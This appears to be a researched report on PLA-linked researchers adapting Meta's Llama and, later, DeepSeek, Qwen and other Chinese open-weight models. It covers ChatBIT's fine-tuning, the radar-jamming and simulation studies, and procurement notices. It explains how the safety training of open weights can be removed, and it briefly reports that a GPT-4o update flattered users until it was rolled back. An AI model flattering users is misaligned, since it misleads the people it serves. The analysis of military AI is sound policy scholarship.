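# Chinese military research and the move from Meta's Llama to Qwen, DeepSeek and other domestic open models

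## Open-weight models, the Chinese military and the documents outsiders can read

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numerical values set in training, are available for anyone, including a military, to download and run on their own machines. In 2024, researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, published papers on military tools built on Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta. Meta's terms forbid military use. From 2025, PLA purchasing notices, papers and patents name Chinese models instead, chiefly DeepSeek, from the company of the same name, and Qwen, from the technology group Alibaba.

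The move from Llama to Chinese models affects two disputed questions. One is whether a foreign developer achieves anything by refusing its models to the Chinese military once good Chinese models are free to download. The other is whether Chinese developers could refuse their own state if they wanted to. The answers depend on a few technical facts about open weights and on how much outsiders can learn about the PLA from public documents.

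### What downloading the weights means

A large language model, which produces text, consists of a very large file of numbers and a much shorter program that combines those numbers with whatever the user types. With a closed model, the file stays on the developer's servers, and users send requests to it through an application programming interface (API). Because every request passes through its servers, the developer can check who its customers are, monitor for misuse and enforce a usage policy (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). The developer can also withdraw a model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it rolled back an update of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively.

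Someone who has downloaded the weights runs them on their own hardware. The developer gets no record of the use and cannot recall the file. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, notes that determined users can still find a rehosted copy or keep their own. Users can easily switch off filters that come with the weights, and further training can undo the refusals a developer trained into the model.

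Chinese developers describe their position in the same way. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the AI-safety group Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), says that after release a developer can no longer observe or trace what people do with a model, or attribute misuse to a source. It adds that a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. A developer of open weights who denies knowing of any military use may therefore be telling the truth, but the denial is poor evidence of whether such use occurred. If the military uses the developer's own online service, the developer has a chance to see who is asking. DeepSeek offers its models both as downloads and through such a service.

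### From a public model to a military one

Building a working military tool from a downloadable model takes roughly five steps: choosing a base model, collecting data, fine-tuning, compressing the result and installing it on a closed network. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2024) discuss most of these steps from the Chinese side in *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology*. They work at the Engineering University of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force separate from the PLA.

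A base model is an existing model that developers adapt into a specialised one. Gao and colleagues weigh performance, size, running cost, openness, security and reliability, and complain that there is no agreed test of military suitability. They also argue that civilian models do not understand military language. They describe the Tianji defence model from the Chinese company Yuanting Technology, which incorporates several base models, including the Chinese ChatGLM and Meta's LLaMA.

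Data is the harder part because military text is classified, inconsistent in format and scattered across unconnected networks, and people without military training cannot label it. Gao and colleagues suggest synthetic data, which is text generated by a model, as one way around the shortage. A related technique, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek openly used distillation to train smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model.

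Fine-tuning is further training of the base model on the smaller, specialised dataset. Done in full, it adjusts every weight and needs far more memory than merely running the model, because the training software keeps running statistics on each value it changes. The common shortcut is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. Most of a language model consists of matrices, rectangular tables of weights that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ untouched and learns a correction to it, which it writes as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For an input x, the output becomes

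h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. The number of values to train is r × (d + k), which *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates with a rank of 8.

The 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama makes a convenient example ("parameter" is another word for a weight). Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, give its width as 5,120 and its depth as 40 layers. For one square matrix in its attention mechanism, the part that relates the words of a text to one another, the sums are:

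- full fine-tuning: 5,120 × 5,120 = 26,214,400 values
- LoRA at rank 8: 8 × (5,120 + 5,120) = 81,920 values

That is one value in 320. Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices per layer in OpenAI's GPT-3. Doing the same in this model's 40 layers means training about 6.6 million values, or 0.05 percent of the model. At 16 bits each, they take up about 13 megabytes. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ and store the sum, so the adapted model has the same size and speed as the original.

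The memory saved makes fine-tuning feasible for a small laboratory. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, also compressed the frozen weights during training, which let them fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. Fine-tuning with less memory does not make up for missing data, though, and Gao and colleagues doubt that it is enough for hard military tasks. They propose a second round of general training on military text, followed by fine-tuning and then training on users' preferences, which is a much bigger job.

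Developers commonly store each of a model's weights in 16 bits. Quantization compresses the model by rounding the weights so that each takes 8 bits, 4 bits or fewer. The memory needed for the weights alone, in gigabytes, is the number of parameters in billions times the bits per weight, divided by eight.

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
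| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |

The bottom row is the size of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which the company released at 8 bits. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025), from the state-owned operator China Unicom, reports tests of both models at lower precision. The 4-bit version of R1 was 377 gigabytes, somewhat above the figure in the table because the method keeps some weights at higher precision. With a long text in working memory, it needed 568 gigabytes, or 71 on each chip of an ordinary eight-chip server. Its average score on nine tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell by 0.68 percent. A 3-bit version of the researchers' own design needed 59 gigabytes a chip, lost 0.34 percent, and fits on a single server with either Huawei's Ascend 910B chips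 or Nvidia's. There is a limit to how far the weights can be rounded, and a standard 2-bit version of V3 lost almost 9 percent. Still, a model that was near the front of the field in early 2025 fits in one machine with Chinese-designed chips, and a 32-billion-parameter model needs far less memory.

The last step is installation, and Gao and colleagues want military models to run offline on physically isolated networks, with regular checks on their output. This rules out closed models unless the developer cooperates. American forces can get that cooperation, and the same review describes how the US contractor Palantir brings GPT-4 into controlled military networks. Open-weight models are the obvious choice for a military that American developers turn away.

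### The PLA, its universities and civilian technology

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation as a passage from mechanization (machinery) through informatization (networks and data) to intelligentization (AI and other emerging technologies). In "intelligentized warfare", which is combat at that last stage, AI helps to gather data, speed up decisions and direct precise strikes. The PLA was still working out the doctrine and experimenting in 2024, according to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The department sees three military uses for language models in particular: writing code for cyber operations, answering questions for decision-makers and tailoring content for influence campaigns. On the second use, Probasco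 and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), report that the PLA regards AI decision aids as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps.

Much of the technology comes from outside the defence industry, and military-civil fusion is the state policy meant to bring it in. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007, and Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in 2015. By then, transfers ran mainly in the other direction, from civilian firms and universities to the military. Officials have used the phrase less in public in recent years, though the aims appear unchanged. In AI, the policy works through conferences, research funds,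 industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks. The existence of these channels does not show that any particular company has transferred anything to the military.

Two of the institutions that recur in the documents belong to the PLA. The Academy of Military Science leads and coordinates military science for the whole armed forces, according to the *China Defence Universities Tracker*, a database compiled by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). The academy works on doctrine as well as technology and has an AI research centre. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is the PLA's main science and engineering university. By its own account, NUDT took its present form in 2017, when it absorbed several other military colleges.

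The "Seven Sons of National Defense" are civilian universities with long-standing defence work: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has administered them since 2008, according to the Indian research centre CCAS. McFaul and colleagues found them among the PLA's top suppliers of AI-related goods and services in 2023 and 2024. They also publish a great deal of ordinary science, and the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia (2024), at Harvard, has examined their collaboration with American universities. ASPI identifies a wider group of PLA-linked institutions, counting at least 68 universities that officially belong to the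 defence system or answer to the agency that supervises the defence industry. An author's affiliation with one of these universities is a reason to look more closely at a paper, but it does not make the project military.

### Papers, patents and purchasing notices

Developers cannot see what happens to open weights, so outsiders mostly depend on what users write about their own work. Three kinds of document are useful for this.

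Research papers are the most detailed. A good one lists its authors and their institutions, the base model, the training data and the test results. This is enough to show that particular people adapted a particular model, but not that any military unit uses the result. Secrecy also affects what is published. Gao and colleagues say they chose their military scenarios with secrecy rules in mind, and they illustrate planning with one combat case and one earthquake rescue. Papers can also appear months after they are submitted. The journal received theirs in April 2024 and published it that October, so a paper from early 2025 that uses Llama may only reflect a choice made the year before.

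Patents are weaker evidence that a model is in use, though they are sometimes better evidence of intent. An application names an owner and describes how an invention would work, but the applicant need not have built it, and the text may list several language models as interchangeable examples. China normally publishes applications about 18 months after filing, or sooner if the applicant asks. It keeps a separate class of national defence patents secret.

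Purchasing notices come from the military itself, so they carry more weight than a professor's paper. A tender or request for proposal invites suppliers to bid, so it shows what a PLA unit wanted. An award notice shows who won the contract. Neither proves that the supplier delivered or that soldiers use the product. The two CSET studies, the largest public analyses of such notices, cover 2023 and 2024. The documents they examined tend to concern small sums, and the requests mostly had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. They also think the PLA aimed these notices largely at companies new to defence work, so the notices may overstate the role of commercial technology.

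All three kinds of document leave out classified work. McFaul and colleagues say their count of awards is almost certainly lower than the true total and should not be treated as representative. Checking is also difficult because the requests that Probasco and colleagues read are no longer online. The team withheld references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so other researchers have to ask for them.

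Both teams picked out AI-related notices with keyword searches and language models, so what they searched for also limited what they could find. Counts of base models have the same problem. A search for "DeepSeek" misses notices that ask for "a large language model" and leave the choice to the supplier. A document that mentions only "DeepSeek 32B" could fairly count for either DeepSeek or Alibaba, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is an Alibaba model that DeepSeek trained further on R1's outputs. The public record is therefore better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is.

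### Four forms of refusal

"Refusal" covers any attempt by a developer to deny a military its model. It can take four forms, which fail in different ways.

A developer can forbid military use in its licence, but the downloaded model works just as well for a user who ignores the ban. A breach gives the developer a legal claim and perhaps causes some embarrassment. To enforce the claim, the developer must learn of the breach and find a court that will act against the user.

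A developer can block access to a model only when the model runs on the developer's servers or a partner's. It can then refuse customers by country or identity and cut off those it catches later. But users can disguise who they are, and they keep the answers they have already collected, which they could use for distillation.

Withholding a model's weights is the strongest technical barrier, unless they are stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it warned that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. It also estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. By that estimate, withholding weights denies a rival military the newest capabilities for some months, and the rival can use open models in the meantime.

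Finally, a developer can refuse to provide on-site engineers, custom training or technical support. Apart from the licence, this is the only form of refusal still open to a company after it has published its weights. How much it hinders the military depends on the military's own staff and contractors. The papers on LoRA and quantization are public, and the developer could never have supplied the scarce ingredient, military data.

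## ChatBIT and the other Llama-based military studies of 2024

ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions, is the clearest documented case of PLA researchers using an American open-weight model. Six researchers described it in a June 2024 paper in National Defense Technology, an NUDT journal. On 1 November 2024, reports by Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, drew wide attention to the paper. The reports also covered other Chinese studies that used Llama for radar jamming, simulated combat and policing.

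### How the researchers built ChatBIT

In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted a language model that could help with open-source intelligence, which means collecting and analysing public material such as news reports and websites. They complained that existing models hallucinate, stating false things fluently, so a military analyst cannot use their output as it stands.

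The team gathered about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, a Jamestown report (Cheung, 2024), cites the paper in its account of LoRA, so the team probably used that shortcut, which would have kept training costs low. Using internet records spared the team the search for scarce classified text, but ChatBIT presumably learned little that a patient reader could not have found online.

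Three of the six authors, including the first, Zhang Huaping, work at Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons. A fourth is at Minzu University of China, a civilian university. The other two work at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, Geng Guotong at its Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei at its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. Their participation is stronger evidence of military involvement than a professor's past defence contracts would be. Cheung credits ChatBIT to the academy alone, omitting the university where half the authors work. The only grant listed with the abstract comes from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation, a municipal fund for ordinary science.

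The chatbot's name also points to the university, whose English abbreviation is BIT. In late 2023, five of its computer scientists published a test of ChatGPT's Chinese, using 11 datasets and six kinds of task. Two of them, Zhang Huaping and Li Chunjin, later worked on the military paper. *Evaluation on ChatGPT for Chinese Language Understanding* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that ChatGPT did well at summaries and reading comprehension but made factual errors when answering from memory. The paper ended with a progress report on "our ChatBIT", so the name is older than the military study. Either the military version was developed from a chatbot the laboratory was already building, or the team reused the name.

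Zhang's career shows why it is hard to call such a laboratory civilian or military. Zhang founded ICTCLAS, a well-known program that splits Chinese text into words, and has led projects for both the national science foundation and defence funds, according to the Beijing Institute of Technology profile *Huaping Zhang*. In 2022 Zhang's work on big data won a second prize in the National Defense Science and Technology Progress Award.

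### What the scores measure

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American academics had also made from Llama. On military questions, ChatBIT scored higher on all four of the measures they used:

- BLEU: 2.39 points higher
- ROUGE-1: 3.21 points higher
- ROUGE-2: 2.26 points higher
- ROUGE-L: 1.59 points higher

BLEU and ROUGE both compare a model's answer with a reference answer that the testers treat as correct. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the runs of one to four words in the model's answer also occur in the reference, and it penalises answers that are too short. ROUGE comes from work on automatic summaries and, in its original form, measures how much of the reference appears in the model's answer. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words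 that occurs in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between.

Suppose the reference answer is "The missile has a range of 300 kilometres." Two possible answers, one false and one true, would get these scores out of 100:

| Answer | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The missile has a range of 900 kilometres" (false) | 71 | 88 | 71 | 88 |
| "It can hit targets 300 kilometres away" (true) | 0 | 25 | 14 | 25 |

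The false answer repeats seven of the reference's eight words. The true answer shares only "300" and "kilometres" with the reference, and scores zero on BLEU because no three-word sequence matches. An intelligence analyst cares mostly about the number, but these scores give it no more weight than "of" or "a".

The scores reported by Zhang and colleagues cannot establish their conclusion that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information than Vicuna. A model trained on 100,000 military dialogues learns their vocabulary and phrasing, which raises the overlap whether or not the facts improve. Subject experts would have to check ChatBIT's answers one by one to find out whether it hallucinates less. The margins are also small for a specialised model, and Vicuna was a weak baseline because its developers had not prepared it for military questions. A comparison with GPT-4 or a good Chinese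 model would have been more useful to anyone choosing a tool.

The researchers also printed sample answers, two of which Cheung describes. ChatBIT's answer about the United States Army Research Laboratory correctly described the lab's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna's answer was wrong. On two Chinese measures of how much a weapon adds to a force's fighting power, ChatBIT's explanation was detailed and Vicuna's was superficial. These answers are better evidence than the scores because readers can judge them directly, but two is a very small sample, and the researchers chose which answers to print.

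### Two errors in the coverage

Cheung makes clear that Vicuna was the model claimed to be about 90 percent as good as GPT-4, but many readers came away believing this about ChatBIT. The figure reached a wide audience through Reuters, where Pomfret and Pang wrote in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that ChatBIT had beaten some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's "ChatGPT-4". A headline in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* soon applied the figure to ChatBIT itself.

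Beating Vicuna does not show that ChatBIT is at least 90 percent as good as GPT-4. The 90 percent figure referred to the general quality of Vicuna's conversation, while ChatBIT beat Vicuna on word overlap in military answers. The comparison with GPT-4 seems to be a misreading even for Vicuna. Its developers used GPT-4 to judge the answers, but they claimed about 90 percent of the quality of ChatGPT, which was weaker than GPT-4 at the time.

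The other error concerns the base model. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July, both with a 13-billion-parameter version. Pomfret and Pang name "Llama 2 13B" but date its release to February 2023, which fits only the first Llama. Cheung also says Llama 2, but describes a model trained on one trillion tokens (words and word fragments) and refers readers to the February 2023 paper, and both details fit the first Llama. Another version of the Reuters story, in OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, has "an earlier Llama 13B".

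Zhang and colleagues give ChatBIT's base model in their abstract as "LLaMA-13B", with the capital letters Meta used for the first Llama model and no number 2. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, also gives the base as Llama 13B. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, repeats the mistake of calling it Llama 2.

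The version of Llama used affects which of Meta's licences applied to the project and what we can infer from ChatBIT about the PLA's abilities. By June 2024 the first Llama was 16 months old and Meta had released two newer generations, so ChatBIT is a poor guide to what the same team could have done with the best free model available then.

### Radar jamming at AVIC

Cheung describes an October 2024 paper in which researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) used Llama 2 to work out how an aircraft under threat should jam enemy radar. Jamming means sending out radio signals that hide the aircraft or confuse the radar about where it is. AVIC is the state group that builds most of China's military aircraft.

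The design has two levels. Llama 2 chooses the general jamming settings at the upper level, and a reinforcement learning agent at the lower level adjusts the jamming from moment to moment as the opponent manoeuvres. Such an agent learns by trial and error in a simulation, gradually favouring the actions that earn higher numerical rewards. The AVIC team also appears to have tuned Llama 2 with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers to train a model to prefer the better ones.

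In one simulation, the combined system raised the reward by about 25 to 31 percent, which Cheung takes to mean more successful jamming and fewer wasted actions. The percentage is hard to interpret without the reward formula, which the researchers write themselves. For example, a formula might give the agent 10 points each time the radar loses the aircraft and subtract 1 point for each burst of jamming. An agent that escapes the radar six times with 20 bursts would score 40. If it learned to escape six times with only 10 bursts, it would score 50, a 25 percent increase, even though the radar lost the aircraft no more often.

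A higher reward shows that the agent got better at the simulated task, and that the language model probably helped. It is much weaker evidence of how the agent would perform in a real engagement. The simulated radar behaves as its programmers expect, but real radar operators change frequencies and tactics, and their governments keep the details secret. If the simulated radar is inaccurate, what the agent learns may not work against a real one.

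The paper's title refers to training driven by language models, and Pomfret and Pang quote a similar phrase about training jamming strategies. This suggests that Llama 2 may have been needed only on the ground, to help train the small agent. This would be more practical than running a large language model aboard the aircraft, since a fighter has little room for computers and a jammer must react faster than such a model can generate text. It would also make the use of Llama almost impossible to detect, because the finished jammer would contain none of Meta's weights.

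### Simulated forces at Norinco

Norinco, the China North Industries Group, is a state arms maker under American sanctions. In August 2024, researchers at one of its institutes presented a paper at a systems engineering conference on computer-generated forces, the software-controlled soldiers, vehicles and units in a military simulation. Armed forces use them to fill training exercises with opponents and allies without needing a human player for each one. Traditional computer-generated forces follow fixed rules, so trainees can learn to predict them.

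The Norinco team wanted to use a language model to make these units less predictable. In the design Cheung reports, the model reads a description of the simulated battlefield and proposes decisions that fit the mission. It also writes varied scripts for individual units, so that they can act together and respond to terrain, threats and enemy movements. A diagram in the paper shows a training loop for Llama 2-70B, the largest Llama 2. Cheung also cites the paper in an account of using human feedback to shape the behaviour of simulated forces, so the team may have used that technique too.

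This model has 70 billion parameters, so its weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits or 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. That would be demanding for a laptop at the front but ordinary for a training centre with its own servers. Wrong answers also do less harm in a training exercise than in an intelligence report, and an odd decision by a simulated tank company may even be good practice for the trainees. In that respect, the Norinco proposal is a better use of an error-prone language model than ChatBIT is.

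There is less evidence that it worked. Cheung reports no test result for the Norinco design, only the researchers' expectation that it would make simulations more realistic. Units that behave in varied ways don't necessarily behave like a real enemy, and a language model can write a plausible order that no trained officer would give. For a convincing test, researchers would ask experienced officers to judge the simulated forces, or check whether trainees who practised against them did better afterwards.

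### Police work in Yueqing

In August 2024 the journal of Zhejiang Police College published an article about police experience with AI in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang Province on China's east coast. Cheung cites this article and a June 2024 article in a security industry magazine as sources on the use of Llama-based models in "smart policing". Pomfret and Pang are probably referring to the June article when they write that Llama had helped to process large amounts of police data.

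A model would mostly do office work, pulling the important facts out of reports, summarizing incidents and sorting them by type, which would leave officers more time for emergencies. It could also search social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records together and suggest where the police should focus, which is more worrying for the people of Yueqing. Cheung describes the techniques as under study and gives no measurement of how well they worked.

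The police are separate from the PLA, so neither article is evidence of military use. Cheung's report moves back and forth between the police and the PLA, which makes the distinction easy to miss. For example, one passage lists ways of adapting Llama for military and security purposes, including building collections of text from classified documents. Its footnote cites the June policing article, so the passage doesn't show that the PLA trained Llama on military secrets.

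Cheung cites the Yueqing article for two problems that military users would also face. Llama's training data is too general for specialised work, and large models need compressing before they will run on modest computers. A city police force can solve both with the same public methods as a military laboratory or a weapons company, namely fine-tuning and quantization.

### How outside experts read the papers

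Sunny Cheung told Pomfret and Pang that the papers were the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically studying open-weight models, Meta's in particular, for military purposes. The ChatBIT paper is substantial evidence of study, because it names two researchers at the PLA's leading research body and the model they used. The evidence that the study was systematic is weaker. AVIC and Norinco are state companies that supply the PLA, Yueqing's police are outside the military, and nothing published links their projects. They used at least three different Llama models for unrelated tasks. This looks more like several groups independently trying a good free model than a programme, although together they could still do a great deal of military research.

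Cheung goes further in the Jamestown report and concludes that adapted versions of Llama are improving China's defence capabilities. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT had achieved much, calling its 100,000 records a drop in the ocean beside the trillions of tokens that go into most models. If the average record had 500 tokens, the whole collection would total 50 million, or one twenty-thousandth of the text on which Meta trained the first Llama-13B.

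But the comparison confuses pretraining with fine-tuning. ChatBIT did not have to learn language from its 100,000 records, because it was built on a model Meta had already pretrained. Vicuna's developers needed only about 70,000 conversations for fine-tuning, so the size of ChatBIT's dataset is no reason to dismiss the project. Pineau was right to ask what capability the researchers had actually gained, which word-overlap scores do not measure. As an executive at Meta, whose model the PLA had used, Pineau also had an interest in the answer.

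Meta replied that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its rules. The Chinese defence ministry, the institutions and the researchers did not respond to Reuters, which could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities. The paper mentions plans to explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, but does not indicate that anyone had put the chatbot into service.

William Hannas, lead analyst at CSET, thought it was impossible to keep China "out of the cookie jar" because the best Chinese and American AI scientists work together too closely for China to miss out on new developments. His argument is convincing about knowledge, since no licence could have kept Chinese researchers from learning how to build or fine-tune a language model. But a company can publish a method and still keep the trained model's weights to itself. If Meta had never released Llama's weights, Zhang's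 team would have had to start from another model. How much that would have hindered them depends on the alternatives, which by 2024 included several Chinese models.

### What became of ChatBIT

Public accounts since November 2024 have added very little about ChatBIT. The RSIS commentary of July 2025 treats it as a tool for battlefield intelligence and operational decisions, which is closer to what the researchers hoped for than to what they tested. It gives no new information about ChatBIT's performance or users. Haver repeats the paper's main facts and warns that people who develop or sell such tools have reasons to exaggerate how well they work. Work on ChatBIT may have stopped after the seven-page paper, or it may have continued on a closed network that outsiders cannot see.

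Geng Guotong, who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper, continued with the same kind of work. In December 2024, Geng's centre at the Academy of Military Science applied for a patent on a way to turn English-language websites into short Chinese news briefs for intelligence staff. The plan was again to fine-tune a general model, because the applicants thought general models lacked the understanding and judgement that military open-source intelligence requires. Zhang and colleagues had made much the same complaint in June, and its repetition suggests that Geng's centre did not think ChatBIT had solved the problem.

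Other military institutions were still interested in Llama that autumn. Haver describes an NUDT patent application from October 2024 for a system in which a user asks for information in ordinary language and a model works out the steps for processing satellite images. The application repeatedly names two of Meta's smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B.

These documents already included Chinese alternatives to Llama. Geng's application lists Llama alongside BLOOM, a model from an international research project, and Chinese model families from Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu (ChatGLM) and Baichuan. Norinco researchers had presented their Llama 2 design in August. In October, the group's Ordnance Science and Research Academy applied for a patent on a military intelligence model built on ChatGLM. The academy proposed to train the model on public material as well as reports from human sources, intercepted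 signals, maps and satellite images. It received the patent in May 2025.

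## What the Chinese military's purchasing notices asked for, 2024 to 2026

By late 2024, PLA units were also asking for Chinese models in their purchasing notices. They have wanted them for cyber training, drone control, translation and hospital paperwork. It is harder to establish how often they ask, and published counts range from a dozen documents to more than 9,000.

### Why the counts differ

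CSET has the largest collection of these notices. Probasco and colleagues drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They defined AI broadly enough to include drones, virtual-reality equipment and data storage, but excluded medical systems. They chose not to count requests by technique or task because some documents give too little detail and others mix several tasks, so the total doesn't show how many requests were for language models or for any particular model.

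A few of the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe did involve language models. One unit wanted a model to collect "cognitive domain information" from the internet, which in PLA usage means material for influencing how people think and decide. Another wanted a model to search online data for early signs of an infectious disease. Another request was for "large foundation models" that could work together on video, speech, text and code from news and government sources. Probasco and colleagues mention no particular model in any of these cases, and the units may have left the choice to suppliers.

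In April 2026, CSET's McFaul and Bresnick reported in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that they had read PLA requests for language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, the speech-technology company iFlytek and others. They gave examples but no count, and said a full study would follow. The study was not among CSET's latest listed reports in October 2026, so the best-documented collection of requests apparently still has no public figure for how often the PLA asks for any given model.

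The Jamestown Foundation report *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found "dozens" of documents on the PLA's procurement platform that explicitly requested DeepSeek-based tools, all from the six months before the report came out in October. Cheung's whole collection contained several hundred tenders. Charles Sun's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), reposted by QOSHE from The Diplomat, confuses the two figures and credits Jamestown with finding hundreds of DeepSeek-specific tenders.

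Reuters saw the Jamestown report before publication and also ran its own search. In *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025), a Reuters story carried by TechCentral, Eduardo Baptista and Fanny Potkin counted a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. They could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders. Their count is the lowest and probably the most reliable, since they had seen each document and had no policy to promote. The ratio of twelve to one is less reliable, because a single Qwen tender is too small a sample and several of the smaller models that carry DeepSeek's name are retrained Qwen models.

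The newest evidence comes from a joint report that John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, released on 20 November 2026. The House Select Committee on China announced it as *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*. The report is about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and none of its five main findings is about PLA purchasing, but the committees used military notices as supporting evidence. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, describes five of these notices.

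| Who searched | Period | Material | Notices naming a Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | 2023 and 2024 | More than 9,000 AI-related requests | No count |
| McFaul and Bresnick | Three years to early 2026 | Thousands of AI-related documents | Examples only |
| Cheung and Lau | Six months of 2025 | Several hundred tenders | Dozens for DeepSeek |
| Reuters | 2025 | Hundreds of papers, patents and purchasing records | 12 for DeepSeek, 1 for Qwen |
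| House committees, via IANS | October 2024 to July 2026 | Purchasing records, number unknown | At least 5 |

A senior State Department official gave a higher figure, telling Reuters that DeepSeek appeared in more than 150 procurement records for the PLA and other entities. The "other entities" may account for much of the difference from Reuters' dozen. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List DeepSeek* (2025) cites the official's figure. Garbarino, Moolenaar and other chairmen asked the Pentagon in December 2025 to list DeepSeek as a Chinese military company.

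The official cited those records to support a claim that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" help to China's military and intelligence services. But procurement records cannot show that DeepSeek was willing, since a buyer can install its weights without asking the company. To show that DeepSeek took part, the official would need a contract, a payment or some record of contact.

### The notices in order

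These are the notices for which investigators have published a date and the name of a model:

| Date | What the military wanted | Models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for an office network, open to local adaptation | Zhipu's GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber range in Anhui Province | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for a research laboratory | "DeepSeek-70B", Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
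| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Qwen and DeepSeek | IANS |
| May 2026 | Software development on a network without internet | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |
| 10 July, year uncertain | A cyber range | DeepSeek | IANS |

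IANS gives no year for the May and July notices. Its story is from November 2026, so the dates would normally be in 2026, and there is no reason to doubt that for the May and 2 July notices.

The GLM notice is one of the most useful of the eight because of its date. It was issued the month before the ChatBIT news broke and about three months before DeepSeek released R1 and became famous. At least one part of the PLA was therefore seeking a Chinese model before Meta had publicly objected to military use of Llama and before DeepSeek was the obvious choice.

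In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory wanted sixteen H100s to help model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, presumably how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. It planned to use Qwen-32B and "DeepSeek-70B", which was probably a Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained. Language models could write simulation code or search the technical literature, though they are not an obvious tool for this sort of physics.

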